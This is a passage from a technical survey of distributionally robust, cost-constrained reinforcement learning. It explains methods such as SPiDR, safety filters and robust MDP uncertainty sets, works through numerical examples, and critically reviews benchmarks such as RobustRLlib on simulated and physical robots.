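5. Train the policy with any ordinary constrained algorithm, using the penalized cost and the original budget.

Suppose four simulators predict that the robot will be at 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1 m after a step. Their mean is 1.05, and their variance is (0.0025 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 + 0.0025)/4 = 0.0125. With λ = 80, the penalty is 1.0. The policy can avoid most of this penalty if it can reach its goal through states where the predictions are closer together.

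The variance depends only on how far the predictions are from one another. If all four simulators predict 1.05 m because they share the same error in the floor model, the penalty is zero, even if the real robot slides to 1.6 m. Conversely, simulators that model random gusts accurately can disagree because of the gusts alone, which penalizes the policy for a risk they already account for.

The safety theorem applies to the idealized penalty. It assumes that some policy can meet the penalized budget, that expected future cost changes smoothly with the state, and that the gap between every simulator and reality is finite. To justify the variance as a substitute, *SPiDR* needs three more assumptions:

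- The real transition model and every simulator are within a fixed Kullback-Leibler divergence of the simulators' average.
- The possible states lie within a bounded region.
- The predictions always have some minimum spread.

The first assumption fails if the real robot can do something that none of the simulators allows, because the divergence is then infinite. The third assumption rules out exact agreement among the simulators. Under these assumptions, the gap is, with high probability, at most a multiple of the variance plus some error terms. Adding comparison simulators reduces some of those terms, but not the one for the mismatch between simulation and reality, and λ has to be large enough to cover that term.

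The paper recommends measuring *v* in simulation and setting the initial λ so that the penalty is about as large as an ordinary cost. Engineers then lower λ in tests on the real system until the measured cost is close to the budget. This method is reasonable when costs are frequent and small. For the example robot, whose severe collisions may happen once in 1,000 episodes, a short series of tests wouldn't show that the penalty had become too small.

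In six simulated tasks with a deliberate mismatch between training and testing, the method met the budget in all six and domain randomization exceeded it in all six. One task trained a race car on a simplified model and tested it on a version with tyre forces and motor dynamics. Widening the range of throttle settings in training from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make domain randomization safe in that task. The penalty exceeded the actual gap in cost in all six tasks, though barely for a walking humanoid. Eight comparison simulators were enough in the three tasks where their number was varied, and using up to 32 added little training time. The method also met its budgets on two physical robots.

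### Checking actions during operation

A designer can also leave the policy unchanged and add a filter that overrides unsafe actions. *Distributionally Safe Reinforcement Learning under Model Uncertainty* (Chriat and Sun, 2023) uses a control barrier function, which measures how far the system is from danger and limits how fast it may approach. The filter looks for the smallest change to the policy's action that keeps the system safe under the worst distribution of disturbances in a Wasserstein set.

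Solving for the worst case puts one optimization problem inside another, and the inner one searches an infinite-dimensional space of distributions. Chriat and Sun replace that inner search with one over limited shifts to sampled disturbances. They alternate between correcting the action and making the disturbance worse, using the derivatives of the first step to guide the second. On simple simulated systems, their method was considerably safer than a policy that ignored the uncertainty. It assumes that disturbances add to the motion and that controls affect it linearly.

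A filter from May 2026 drops both assumptions. Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, give the system a backup policy, such as circling in a clear area, and look for the latest moment at which it can still switch safely. At each time step, the filter does the following:

1. For each possible switching time, simulate many runs that follow the ordinary policy until then and the backup policy afterwards.
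2. Record the smallest safety margin *H* in each run, such as the distance to an obstacle.
3. Count a run as a failure if *H* is at most *L*β, where β is the radius of the ambiguity set and *L* is the most that *H* can change per unit of disturbance.
4. Compute an upper confidence limit on the failure probability, and accept the switching time if this limit is low enough.
5. Choose the latest accepted time, or keep the previous choice if there is none.

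The threshold in step 3 takes the place of the worst-case search. The ambiguity set uses the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which limits how far any disturbance can move, while the ordinary version limits only the average. If no disturbance moves by more than β, no margin changes by more than *L*β. A run that could fail after the shift must therefore have had a margin of at most *L*β before it:

$$\sup_{Q:\, W_\infty(Q, P^0) \le \beta} \Pr_Q[H < 0] \ \le\ \Pr_{P^0}[H \le L\beta]$$

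In a racing-car test with *L* = 2 and β = 0.25, a simulated run counted as a failure if the car came within 0.5 m of the track's edge.

This kind of set can't represent a small chance of a large change. With the robot's outcomes at positions 0, 1 and 5, any radius below 1 leaves the training distribution unchanged. A radius of 4 turns every safe outcome into a contact and every contact into a collision, which gives an expected cost of 59.5. The filter suits shifts that affect all disturbances slightly, such as a small error in every measurement.

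Cherenson and colleagues tested it in three simulations:

| System | Safe runs without the new filter | Safe runs with it | Effect on speed or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle avoiding obstacles | 16%, with an earlier filter | 96% | 7.5 s to the goal, up from 6.5 s |
| Racing car | 76% | 92% | 51.6 m/s, down from 52.5 m/s |
| F-16 jet in a canyon | 40% | 88% | 194 m/s, down from 200 m/s |

In the vehicle test, the filter checked 50 switching times with 1,000 simulated runs each and took about 0.02 seconds per decision. A competing method that planned with a Wasserstein set took 7.3 seconds, too long for a vehicle that chooses a new action every 0.05 seconds. The safety percentages are rough because the vehicle was tested from only 25 starting positions.

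The guarantee applies to each decision separately, so the risk can build up over a run. When the filter allowed a failure probability of up to 0.5 per decision, only 12% of complete runs were safe. With a limit of 0.01, 96% were safe, but the vehicle used the backup policy the whole time and never reached its goal.

The guarantee also assumes a known radius, a valid *L* and a backup policy that reliably keeps the system safe. Cherenson and colleagues designed the backup policies for the car and the jet by hand and didn't formally verify them, so those results are only experimental. The obvious backup for the example robot is to brake, but the filter has to allow for the longer stopping distance on a slippery floor, or it will switch to braking too late.

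### Transferring a safe agent

A robot may also need to keep learning after deployment. Earlier researchers trained a safe agent in a controlled environment and used it to protect learning in a new one, but this was safe only if the safety-relevant dynamics stayed the same. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, remove that requirement. They make the agent robust in the controlled environment, where violations do no harm, and prove that the transfer is safe under an assumption they describe as mild. In their experiments, the policies stayed safe after the dynamics changed.

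Zubia and colleagues (2024) describe the mechanism in an earlier version of the work, *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances*. They train a "guide" while disturbing its actions, and the guide then teaches a "student" in the target environment, whose dynamics are unknown. Disturbed actions can imitate some changes in the world. For example, if the guide commands full braking and gets half, the effect is much like braking on a slippery floor. But they can't imitate a pedestrian who stops without warning, so the designer has to put such pedestrians in the controlled environment.

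## Measuring how much performance the protection costs

A robust policy gives up performance whenever it guards against a shift that doesn't happen. The most direct measure of this conservatism is the lost nominal reward, which is the ordinary policy's reward under the nominal model minus the robust policy's. A designer can also count the safe actions that the robust policy refuses, which stay within budget in every realistic environment but fail the worst-case test. The example robot's action is one of these. It stays within budget in the engineers' worst wet-floor scenario but exceeds it in the worst case over the Wasserstein ball that is large enough to include that scenario. If the radius is large enough, the budget can become impossible to meet.

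### The largest feasible radius

The machine that fails with probability 0.001 at each step has an expected discounted cost of 0.091. Suppose its budget is 0.2. With a total-variation radius of ρ, the worst-case failure probability is 0.001 + ρ at every step, so the budget requires

$$\frac{0.001+\rho}{1-0.99\,(1-0.001-\rho)} \le 0.2$$

This holds for failure probabilities up to about 0.0025, so the largest feasible radius is about 0.0015. The nominal cost is less than half the budget, but increasing the failure probability by 0.15 percentage points per step raises the cost to the budget limit. If the machine has to keep running, no policy meets the budget at a larger radius.

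### Training at several radii

Now suppose the machine earns a reward of 1 per step and the policy can shut it down, which ends the episode and incurs no cost. Larger radii are then feasible, but they shorten the time the machine runs. To measure this trade-off, the designer trains a policy at each of several radii and plots its nominal reward, its worst-case cost and its cost in held-out environments. The table lists these values for policies that run the machine for as long as the worst-case budget allows. The held-out site has a failure probability of 0.003.

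| Radius | Shutdown after | Nominal reward | Worst-case cost | Cost at held-out site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 91.0 | 0.091 | 0.231 |
| 0.001 | Never | 91.0 | 0.167 | 0.231 |
| 0.002 | 153 steps | 74.2 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.005 | 47 steps | 36.9 | 0.200 | 0.106 |
| 0.01 | 22 steps | 19.6 | 0.196 | 0.058 |

A radius of 0.001 doesn't change the policy, so it loses no reward but gives no protection. At 0.002, the policy just meets the cost budget at the held-out site and loses 18% of its nominal reward. At 0.01, it loses 78%, and the extra loss only reduces a cost that was already within budget. The designer should therefore choose a radius of 0.002, or slightly more to allow for errors in the measured cost.

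Real curves are noisier, so a designer needs several training runs per radius to see where the benefit stops. In the multi-agent test described earlier, the return under a large shift rose until the training radius reached 0.2. At larger radii, the return stayed between 0.254 and 0.262, and *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* warns against ranking these radii because the results varied so much.

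*The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (Martin and Belgioioso, 2026) bounds the performance lost to robustness in systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. It compares the robust controller with the best controller for someone who knows the true distribution of disturbances. The robust controller's excess cost grows at most linearly with the Wasserstein radius when the radius is small, and at most quadratically when it is larger. Part of the proof bounds how much a controller's cost can rise within a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ. For a single disturbance with standard deviation *s*, the worst-case cost is at most (1 + ρ/*s*)² times the nominal cost. A radius of a tenth of *s* therefore adds at most 21%, while a radius equal to *s* can quadruple the cost. The analysis assumes that deployment matches the distribution behind the data, so it measures only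 the loss from protecting against sampling error.

### Finding the cause

A policy can be too cautious because the radius is too large, the worst-case distributions are implausible, or the model allows a separate worst case at every step. If the cost in held-out environments stays well below budget as the radius shrinks, the original radius was too large.

The designer has to look at the worst case itself to find implausible distributions. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example from inventory control. If the ambiguity set is rectangular for each state and action, demand can depend on the order, so in the worst case demand is low when the order is large and high when the order is small. Suppose a shop can order 80 or 120 copies, and demand is also 80 or 120. If demand can depend on the order, the worst-case order is always off by 40 copies.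 If it can't, a shop that picks its order by a coin flip is off by only 20 on average. Customers don't see the order, so the second model is more realistic.

*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the last cause with a pendulum of uncertain mass and length. Standard robust training lets both values jump at every step, although a real rod wears slowly. The designer can check for this problem by comparing the worst-case cost with the highest cost under any single model held fixed for the whole episode. A large gap means that letting the model change at every step is responsible. For the machine there is no gap, with both costs at 0.527 for a radius of 0.01, because the same change is the most harmful one at every step.

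Zouitine and colleagues limit how far the physical parameters can change between steps. In simulated control tasks, their methods did better than earlier robust ones when the test conditions stayed within this limit, and they remained robust in standard tests. But the proof of convergence requires the policy to observe the current parameters. A robot often can't measure these, so one version of the method gives the policy the previous state and action to help it infer them.

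Another remedy is to use a "lightning does not strike twice" uncertainty set, which caps the number of steps at which the model may deviate from the nominal one. With a radius of 0.01 and at most 13 deviations, the machine's worst-case cost is 0.196, within the budget of 0.2. Allowing a 14th deviation raises it to 0.202. The cap makes sense for brief disturbances such as power surges, but not for a worn part, which affects every step. Grand-Clément points out that the model also assumes the policy has access to the number of deviations so far, which usually can't be inferred from the states alone.

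### Robust classifiers that fit the training data

Robust training can also reduce ordinary performance without giving any protection. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved a result of this kind for f-divergence sets and classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories.

As with the all-or-nothing rewards discussed earlier, the worst distribution gives every mistake the same extra weight, so the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error. At a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.05, for example, error rates of 10% and 12% rise to 20.7% and 23.4%. The ranking stays the same at any radius until the worst-case error reaches 100%.

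Training normally uses a smoother loss in place of the error count. Hu and colleagues showed that, for common such losses, robust training still produces the best classifier for the training distribution if data are unlimited and the classifier can take any form. With finite data and a restricted classifier, any point where robust training can settle is also one where ordinary training could settle with a steeper loss. The steeper loss gives outliers more influence without making the classifier more robust in the number of mistakes it makes.

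Hu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the training loss and the error count, and to defining the worst case by reweighting every example separately. They propose sorting the data into groups and letting only the proportions of the groups change. The table compares the methods on two of their datasets, where each category is a group.

| Training method | Letters: ordinary error | Letters: error under worst mix | Satellite images: ordinary error | Satellite images: error under worst mix |
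|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.3% | 36.6% | 25.2% | 39.5% |
| Robust, each example reweighted | 15.2% | 34.7% | 30.8% | 47.9% |
| Robust, groups reweighted | 19.3% | 22.5% | 32.2% | 39.6% |

On the letters, grouping raised ordinary error by 5 percentage points and lowered error under the worst mix by 14. On the satellite images, it raised ordinary error by 7 points and did not lower error under the worst mix, so sensible grouping doesn't guarantee a benefit.

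The result applies only partly to control. Designers usually train a policy on the same cost they measure in deployment. The same is true of regression, where Hu and colleagues accept that a steeper loss can bring real robustness. Costs in control also differ in size and timing, so optimizing for the worst case can change which policy is best. This does not happen in a one-step problem with a single all-or-nothing outcome.

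The sensitivity to outliers carries over. If a faulty log entry adds one severe collision to the robot's 3,000 episodes, the worst-case cost over the Kullback-Leibler set of radius 0.05 rises from 1.32 to about 17. Designers should therefore check the highest-cost records by hand before training.

Later work on one-step decisions also restricted the kind of shift. Factored uncertainty sets, for example, limit shifts in contexts and outcomes separately. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) argues that sets defined by distance from the training distribution are so large that they make policies overly conservative. It places the uncertainty in conditional distributions instead.

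### Non-rectangular sets

In sequential problems, the rectangular set may be too large. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, compare it to a cube drawn around a sphere. A circle fills 79% of the square around it, but in ten dimensions the sphere fills only 0.25% of the cube. The rest of the cube lies towards the corners, where many transition probabilities are wrong by a large amount at the same time, which Kumar and colleagues consider very unlikely.

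Their alternative puts one limit on the total deviation across all states and actions. They split the resulting set into infinitely many rectangular sets, each allocating the total differently, and search for the allocation and direction of change that reduce the policy's performance most. This was the first method for evaluating a policy over such a set, and it did much better than brute-force search in experiments.

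The geometric argument is weaker than it looks because a set's volume doesn't measure how likely its members are. One physical cause can also push every state towards a corner at once. A slippery floor makes the robot slide everywhere, so a spherical set may exclude the model it most needs to include. The method also requires a radius small enough that every model in the set is valid. The set extends equally far in both directions, so if a machine's nominal failure probability is 0.001, the set can't include a probability above 0.002 without also including a negative one.

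A different proposal is to build all transition probabilities from a few uncertain factors, each a distribution over next states, mixed in known proportions. Grand-Clément shows that when rewards don't depend on the next state, any policy that doesn't depend on the past has the same worst-case value as with a rectangular set. This is because the worst choice for each factor puts as much probability as possible on low-value states, and that choice is the worst for every state and action. When rewards do depend on the next state, the values can differ, but finding the worst case is NP-hard even with one factor.

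### Weighing several levels of uncertainty

Robust satisficing avoids a fixed radius by allowing more loss at greater distances. *Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead combines several levels of uncertainty. It adds noise of *K* different sizes to a state, estimates future reward and cost at each size, and combines the estimates using weights from a neural network.

The theory uses a fuzzy measure, which can give a group of levels more weight than its members have separately. With a suitable measure, the combined estimate equals a worst case over a set of possible weightings. Wan and colleagues prove that this solves the robust constrained problem if the set stays within the ambiguity set and contains the worst models for both reward and cost. These conditions assume that the measure already reaches the worst case.

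The algorithm as published doesn't secure them. Its network produces weights *g*ₖ that add up to 1, and then solves for an interaction term *h*:

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1+h\,g_k) = 1+h, \qquad h > -1$$

If the weights add up to 1, the only solution is *h* = 0, meaning no interaction, so the method computes an ordinary weighted average apart from a small adjustment to extreme weights. Training adjusts the weights to predict observed rewards and costs, so nothing specifically pushes them towards the most harmful level.

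The method may still help in practice, just as plain averaging over altered next states accounted for most of the safety gain in the RAMU tests. Wan and colleagues added the method to three safe learning algorithms and compared each with RAMU on four control tasks under three kinds of disturbance. The method earned more reward in 83% of the 36 comparisons but had fewer violations in only 53%. Between 5 and 15 levels worked best. One level left the risk high, and 25 made training harder and reduced reward. Wan and colleagues also report that it scales poorly to states with many dimensions.

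### Averaging over the set

*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) explicitly aims for high average performance over the ambiguity set instead of optimizing for the worst case. Successor features predict how much of each reward-relevant quantity a policy will encounter, so a program can evaluate the policy under new rewards without retraining. The paper adds a second set of weights that describes the dynamics.

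The test of the new method used a 3 × 4 grid where moves sometimes slip sideways. After training in four environments, the method chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states on average across 620 combinations of slip probability and step penalty. A version that adapted only to rewards did so in 86.7%. Both received the true rewards at test time, and the new method also received the true dynamics. The experiment therefore measures adaptation to a known change rather than protection against an unknown one, and it had no safety constraint.

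In the machine example, averaging has the same weakness as domain randomization. If half the sites have a failure probability of 0.001 and half 0.003, the average cost is 0.161, which is within the budget, so the policy never shuts the machine down and keeps its full nominal reward. But the cost at the worse sites is 0.231, which exceeds the budget. A weighted average would exceed the budget only if the worse sites had more than 78% of the weight.

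### When caution costs little or raises reward

Protection doesn't always reduce performance much. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compares a robust policy with an ordinary one at radii from 0 to 10. The robust policy had much lower worst-case costs, with no substantial increase in nominal cost. One likely reason is that in these problems, the best response to the estimated state doesn't depend on the size of the disturbances, so robustness only changes how the controller filters its measurements. The test is weak evidence for robots because it used ten random problems with two time steps and no safety budget.

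Caution can increase reward in deployment if the ordinary policy operates too close to a limit. A race car that brakes as late as its simulator allows may overshoot on a real track, losing both reward and safety. In one test by Wan and colleagues, a simulated quadrotor had to hold its position while its physical parameters varied. Their method raised the average reward of a standard safe algorithm from 142 to 156 and cut the violation rate from 28% to 13%. When the quadrotor had to follow a path instead, the violation rate fell from 58% to 38%, but reward also fell, from 203 to 194.

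The designer should plot reward in the held-out environments as well as under the nominal model, because a plot of nominal reward alone would miss gains in those environments. If the robust policy earns more in the held-out environments and less under the nominal model, its overall effect on reward depends on how often deployment resembles each.

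## Testing robust policies under simulated shifts

Worst-case guarantees apply only within the ambiguity set and are often approximate, so designers also test finished policies in altered simulators, where a failure harms nobody. In the broadest recent comparison, robust training helped on average, but its advantage shrank as the shifts grew. One policy with a nearly perfect task score exceeded its cost budget in every episode.

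### Designing the test

The designer should freeze the policy before the test. A policy that keeps learning can adapt to the new conditions, so its score would mix robustness with adaptation. The designer should also decide in advance which saved version of the policy to test, because picking the version with the best test results brings back the optimizer's curse.

Changing one factor at a time shows which change causes a failure. Some settings should lie outside the training range, since a good score inside it may only mean that the policy was trained on those conditions. For example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) doubles the size of the disturbances to a robot's body and joints at test time and varies how often they occur.

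Tests should vary each factor over several levels, because the ranking of policies can change from one level to another. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compares twelve policies for humanoid robots under three levels of change in lighting, camera and scene appearance. One policy had the highest success rate at the mildest level, but another was best at the two stronger levels.

The designer also needs to test factors in combination. Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s and brakes half a metre from a person. If friction drops from 0.6 to 0.45, it stops in 0.45 m. If friction stays at 0.6 but the brake engages 60 ms late, it stops in 0.46 m. The robot passes both tests, but when the changes occur together it needs 0.57 m and hits the person. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten values for each of six factors make a million environments. The designer can instead test combinations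 of changes from the written record that could plausibly occur together.

Finally, researchers should report cost as well as reward. *GzDRL* (2026) compares two policies for a quadrotor that balances a pendulum. On 1,000 episodes with randomized physics, the policy trained with randomized parameters averaged a reward of 643, compared with 440 for the policy trained with fixed ones. These averages don't measure how often either policy crashed.

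### Average scores and worst-case scores

Early papers on robust methods usually tested them in different environments, which made the results hard to compare. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, six simulated control tasks in which up to three physical parameters can vary. The suite runs each policy on an evenly spaced grid of parameter values, so a designer can compute the policy's average score and its score in the worst setting.

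The table shows results for five training methods, averaged over five tasks and ten random seeds. In each column, 0 is the score of ordinary training and 1 is the score of M2TD3, which trains against an adversary that picks the physical parameters.

| Training method | Worst setting | Average over settings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Adversary picks physical parameters (M2TD3) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
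| Adversary applies forces | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Adversary alters actions | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Domain randomization had the best average score, and M2TD3 had the best score in the worst setting, which is the relevant score for a safety budget that has to hold at every site. The differences are uncertain, though, because scores varied a lot between seeds. Both methods also trained on the parameter ranges that the grid covered, so the results don't show how they would do outside those ranges. The suite measured reward but had no separate safety cost.

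*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark with more than 60 tasks, some with safety constraints. Users can disturb a policy's observations, actions, rewards or environment during testing alone or during both training and testing. On a simulated running robot, standard algorithms' performance fell faster when they had trained without the disturbance.

In the benchmark's safety experiments, Gu and colleagues added noise to a walking robot's actions or to the cost it observed, and compared two safe learning methods. One deteriorated quickly, while the other did better with noise than without it. But the noise was also present in training, so the results show how well each method learns under noise, not what happens when noise first appears in deployment.

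Testing with random noise can also make a policy look safer than it is. In another test, false observations chosen by a language model hurt a simulated four-legged robot's performance more than uniform random noise from the same range did.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a 2024 survey, describes both benchmarks as promising but less mature than general libraries for testing robustness in machine learning.

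### The main RobustRLlib study

*RobustRLlib*, which Chen, Hu and colleagues released in October 2026, contains 23 algorithms: six standard ones, 15 robust ones and two robust methods with safety constraints. The experiments cover 273 altered settings, with 220 in the main study, 44 in tests of individual kinds of shift, and nine in tests that include combined shifts.

In the main study, Chen, Hu and colleagues compared six standard algorithms with 14 robust ones on walking robots, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control. They tested online methods, which learn by interacting with a simulator, in half of the settings and offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset, in the other half. They trained each method with five random seeds, froze the policies and ran 20 episodes per setting. On most tasks, a score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to a strong reference policy.

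The settings fell into four levels of shift. For the walking robots, the mildest level changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the strongest by 40%. Robust methods outscored standard ones by an average of 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 points at the strongest. Scores fell in both groups as the shifts grew, and halving every score would shrink the lead by about this much, so the smaller lead isn't evidence that robust methods lose a larger share of their performance than standard ones.

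Levels are also hard to compare between tasks. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, even the mildest level cuts motor strength to 40% of normal.

Most of the methods trained without altered physics, but domain randomization varied the walking robots' gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10% during training. The mildest test level was therefore at the edge of that range, and only the other three levels tested domain randomization on unfamiliar physics.

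The study is of limited use for safety because its main scores are averages over settings, which don't measure the worst case that robust training is meant to improve. It also runs only 20 episodes per trained policy, too few to reveal rare harms. A policy with no collisions in 20 episodes could still have a collision probability as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, while the example robot's budget allows only 0.09%.

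### Gains over a method's own base algorithm

Most robust methods modify an existing base algorithm. If the base is already strong, the robust version may beat the average standard method even when the modification adds nothing. Comparing each robust method with its own base under the same conditions is fairer. The table gives both comparisons in points, with 95% intervals.

| Type of robust method | Gain over its own base | Gain over the average standard method |
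|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) |
| Online, changed environment | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) |
| Offline, changed learning rule | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Offline, changed data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) |
| Offline, generated futures | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) |

The three methods in the last row train on futures predicted by a learned model, and they had the largest lead over the average standard method. But they all build on implicit Q-learning, a strong offline algorithm, and improved on it by only 2.5 points. The interval includes zero, so the improvement may be due to chance.

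Online methods gained more than offline ones. Chen, Hu and colleagues suggest that fixed datasets may contain too little experience relevant to the shifts, and that offline methods must be cautious about actions missing from the data.

The 5.5-point gain on the fairer measure averages three methods, two of which train against an adversary that corrupts observations. Those two trained for about five million steps, while their base algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trained for two million, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. Chen, Hu and colleagues kept the training lengths from the original paper. The comparison also covers few methods, with only one in each of the third and fourth rows. The intervals reflect variation between training runs, not how much the gain would vary with other methods or tasks.

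### Individual and combined shifts

Chen, Hu and colleagues tested whether a designer can choose a method by the shift it was built for. They compared 14 robust and two standard methods under 22 disturbances of a one-legged hopping robot, testing online and offline methods separately. Among the online methods, domain randomization, which targets changes in dynamics, did best under those changes and also under delays. A method that trains against corrupted observations did best under observation errors and also under errors in executed actions. Among the offline methods, the best performer varied with the kind of shift.

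The intended shift was therefore some guide to the online leaders' strengths, but it missed half of them. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) found a similar effect in language models that use software tools. Training with disturbances other than runtime errors still recovered about 27% of the performance lost to runtime errors. The paper attributes this to the models becoming more likely to retry after a failure.

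The combined tests used the strongest online method and the strongest offline method, both designed to handle observation errors. The hopping robot faced changes in friction, mass and motor strength together with pushes, noisy motors and delayed actions. In a second task, an arm pushed an object to a goal. With all shifts active, both methods scored less than half of their normal score, a larger drop than any single shift caused.

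Changes in dynamics did the most harm in both tasks. Delays were second for the hopping robot. They lasted only 8 to 16 ms but lowered its score by about two-thirds, because a late correction makes it fall. For the pushing arm, the second most harmful change was moving the goal, which lowered its score by about a quarter.

The hopping result is more worrying for deployment because most of the changes were moderate. Mass, for example, varied between 0.81 and 1.17 times normal. In the pushing task, the mass of the arm's links ranged from 0.03 to 32 times normal and joint damping reached 1,800 times normal, which few designers would expect a policy to handle. The combined tests left out domain randomization, the leading online method under changed dynamics.

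### Methods with an explicit ambiguity set

These results provide little evidence about distributionally robust optimization in the strict sense, because most of the tested methods rely on adversaries, randomized simulators or altered data. Robust fitted Q-iteration and RAMU come closer. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first, which uses an explicit total-variation set. RAMU uses a risk measure that corresponds to an ambiguity set. The library's "DR-SAC" is domain randomization. The comparison did not include the method of the same name by Cui and colleagues, which uses a Kullback-Leibler set.

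The main study tested robust fitted Q-iteration but not ordinary fitted Q-iteration, so its gain over a base algorithm can't be calculated. It is one of three offline methods with a changed learning rule, which had an average gain of 2.9 points. The published gains put one of the other two about 11 points above the average standard method, so robust fitted Q-iteration and the third method must average about one point below it. The third method was the strongest offline method in the study, so robust fitted Q-iteration probably scored well below the standard methods.

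One likely reason is that the uncertainty set didn't match the test. In a deterministic simulator, each state and action lead to one next state. If a change in gravity alters that next state even slightly, the total-variation distance between the old and new transitions is 1. Chen, Hu and colleagues used radii of 0.3 and 0.5, so their sets excluded such changes.

The worst case in the hopping task is a sudden fall. At a radius of 0.5, the robot has a 50% chance of falling at every step. If a fall ends the episode and earns nothing more, planning for this worst case has the same effect as halving the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.495. A reward ten steps ahead then counts for about 0.09% of an immediate one, instead of 90%. This makes the policy short-sighted without teaching it anything about gravity. A Wasserstein set could include small changes in the next state, so the poor result is evidence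 against this set and radius more than against ambiguity sets in general.

Other evidence comes from papers that introduce new methods. Satheesh and colleagues, for example, measured average return under disturbances absent from training, each lasting a whole episode. Both they and Cui and colleagues report gains in reward, which don't establish that a policy stays within a cost budget.

### Reward and cost on robot tasks

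Chen, Hu and colleagues used two more realistic simulated robots to test RAMU and *SPiDR*, which adds a cost penalty where simulators disagree. They compared both with ordinary PPO, PPO with domain randomization and PPO with an observation adversary. They trained each method with three seeds and tested it on 128 episodes per setting.

In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer without straining its joints. Every episode had a cost budget of 20 for movements near the joint limits. Each of the 14 test settings moved one factor, such as handle friction or action delay, outside the range used for randomized training. Domain randomization and SPiDR both opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes. SPiDR stayed within the cost budget in 84% of episodes, while domain randomization exceeded it in every episode.

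SPiDR's policy and the domain-randomized policy would have scored the same on a test that measured only success. But the domain-randomized policy was trained without a cost constraint, so its training gave it no incentive to protect the joints. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of SPiDR's penalty from the effect of having a constraint at all.

The share of episodes within budget also does not determine whether a policy meets the usual constraint on expected cost. Suppose the budget is 20 and 84% of episodes cost 10. If the rest cost 60, the average is 18, which meets the constraint. If the rest cost 80, the average is 21.2, which violates it. A designer should report both the average cost and the share of episodes over budget.

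In the other task, a humanoid robot had to walk. The two policies with the highest return kept it upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes with delayed actions. According to Chen, Hu and colleagues, only the two robust safe methods kept both performance and safety high on both tasks, and SPiDR did so most consistently.

Training conditions also complicate this comparison. Ordinary PPO and RAMU were trained on the nominal simulator, without altered physics, while the other three methods were trained with randomized conditions. This makes RAMU's result more impressive and SPiDR's lead over it harder to interpret. A fairer comparison would train every method on the same simulators or report the two groups separately.

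### A robot controlled from camera images

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Chen, Hu and colleagues adapted one such model to a task in which two robot arms insert a battery into a computer mouse, then tested it under eight kinds of shift. The score measured how closely the arms followed recorded demonstrations, not how often they inserted the battery.

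The model kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest tested change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest image blur. The size of the change in the image did not predict how much performance fell. Blur altered the image by only 13%, while a change in brightness altered it about seven times as much and had almost no effect on performance.

For this model, an ambiguity set over gravity would protect against a shift that does little harm but not against blur, which is the harmful one. The experiment tested only one model and no robust alternative, so it can't show which training method would help with blur. But a designer can run the same kind of test on an ordinary policy before choosing an ambiguity set, and use the results to decide which shifts the policy most needs protection from.

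## Testing robust policies on robots and field data

Hardware trials are a harder test of robust training than simulation because a real robot also encounters changes that nobody programmed into the simulator, such as tyre slip that the physics model leaves out or a floor that sinks underfoot. These trials are slow, so researchers run few of them. Researchers also usually compare complete training methods, which makes it difficult to tell how much an ambiguity set contributed to a result.

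### A race car and a four-legged robot

*SPiDR*, which penalizes cost where simulators disagree, includes five trials on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a four-legged Unitree Go1, all with policies trained in simulation. The researchers compared SPiDR with domain randomization, which uses the same randomized simulators without the penalty.

The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. The cost of a collision was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so doubling the speed quadrupled the cost. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. Every step in which a joint went beyond 75% of its angle limit had a cost of 1, because extreme joint movements can make the legs collide.

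SPiDR stayed within the cost budget on both robots. Domain randomization met the budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the hardware. The researchers repeated the comparison on the Go1 with a different learning algorithm, PPO, and got the same result.

The cautious policies also earned more reward on the car. The reward counted progress towards the goal, plus a bonus of 1 for every step spent close to it. Policies from domain randomization often overshot the goal and lost some of the bonus, while SPiDR's slower policies did not. On the Go1, caution brought no extra reward, since both methods lost a similar amount between simulation and reality.

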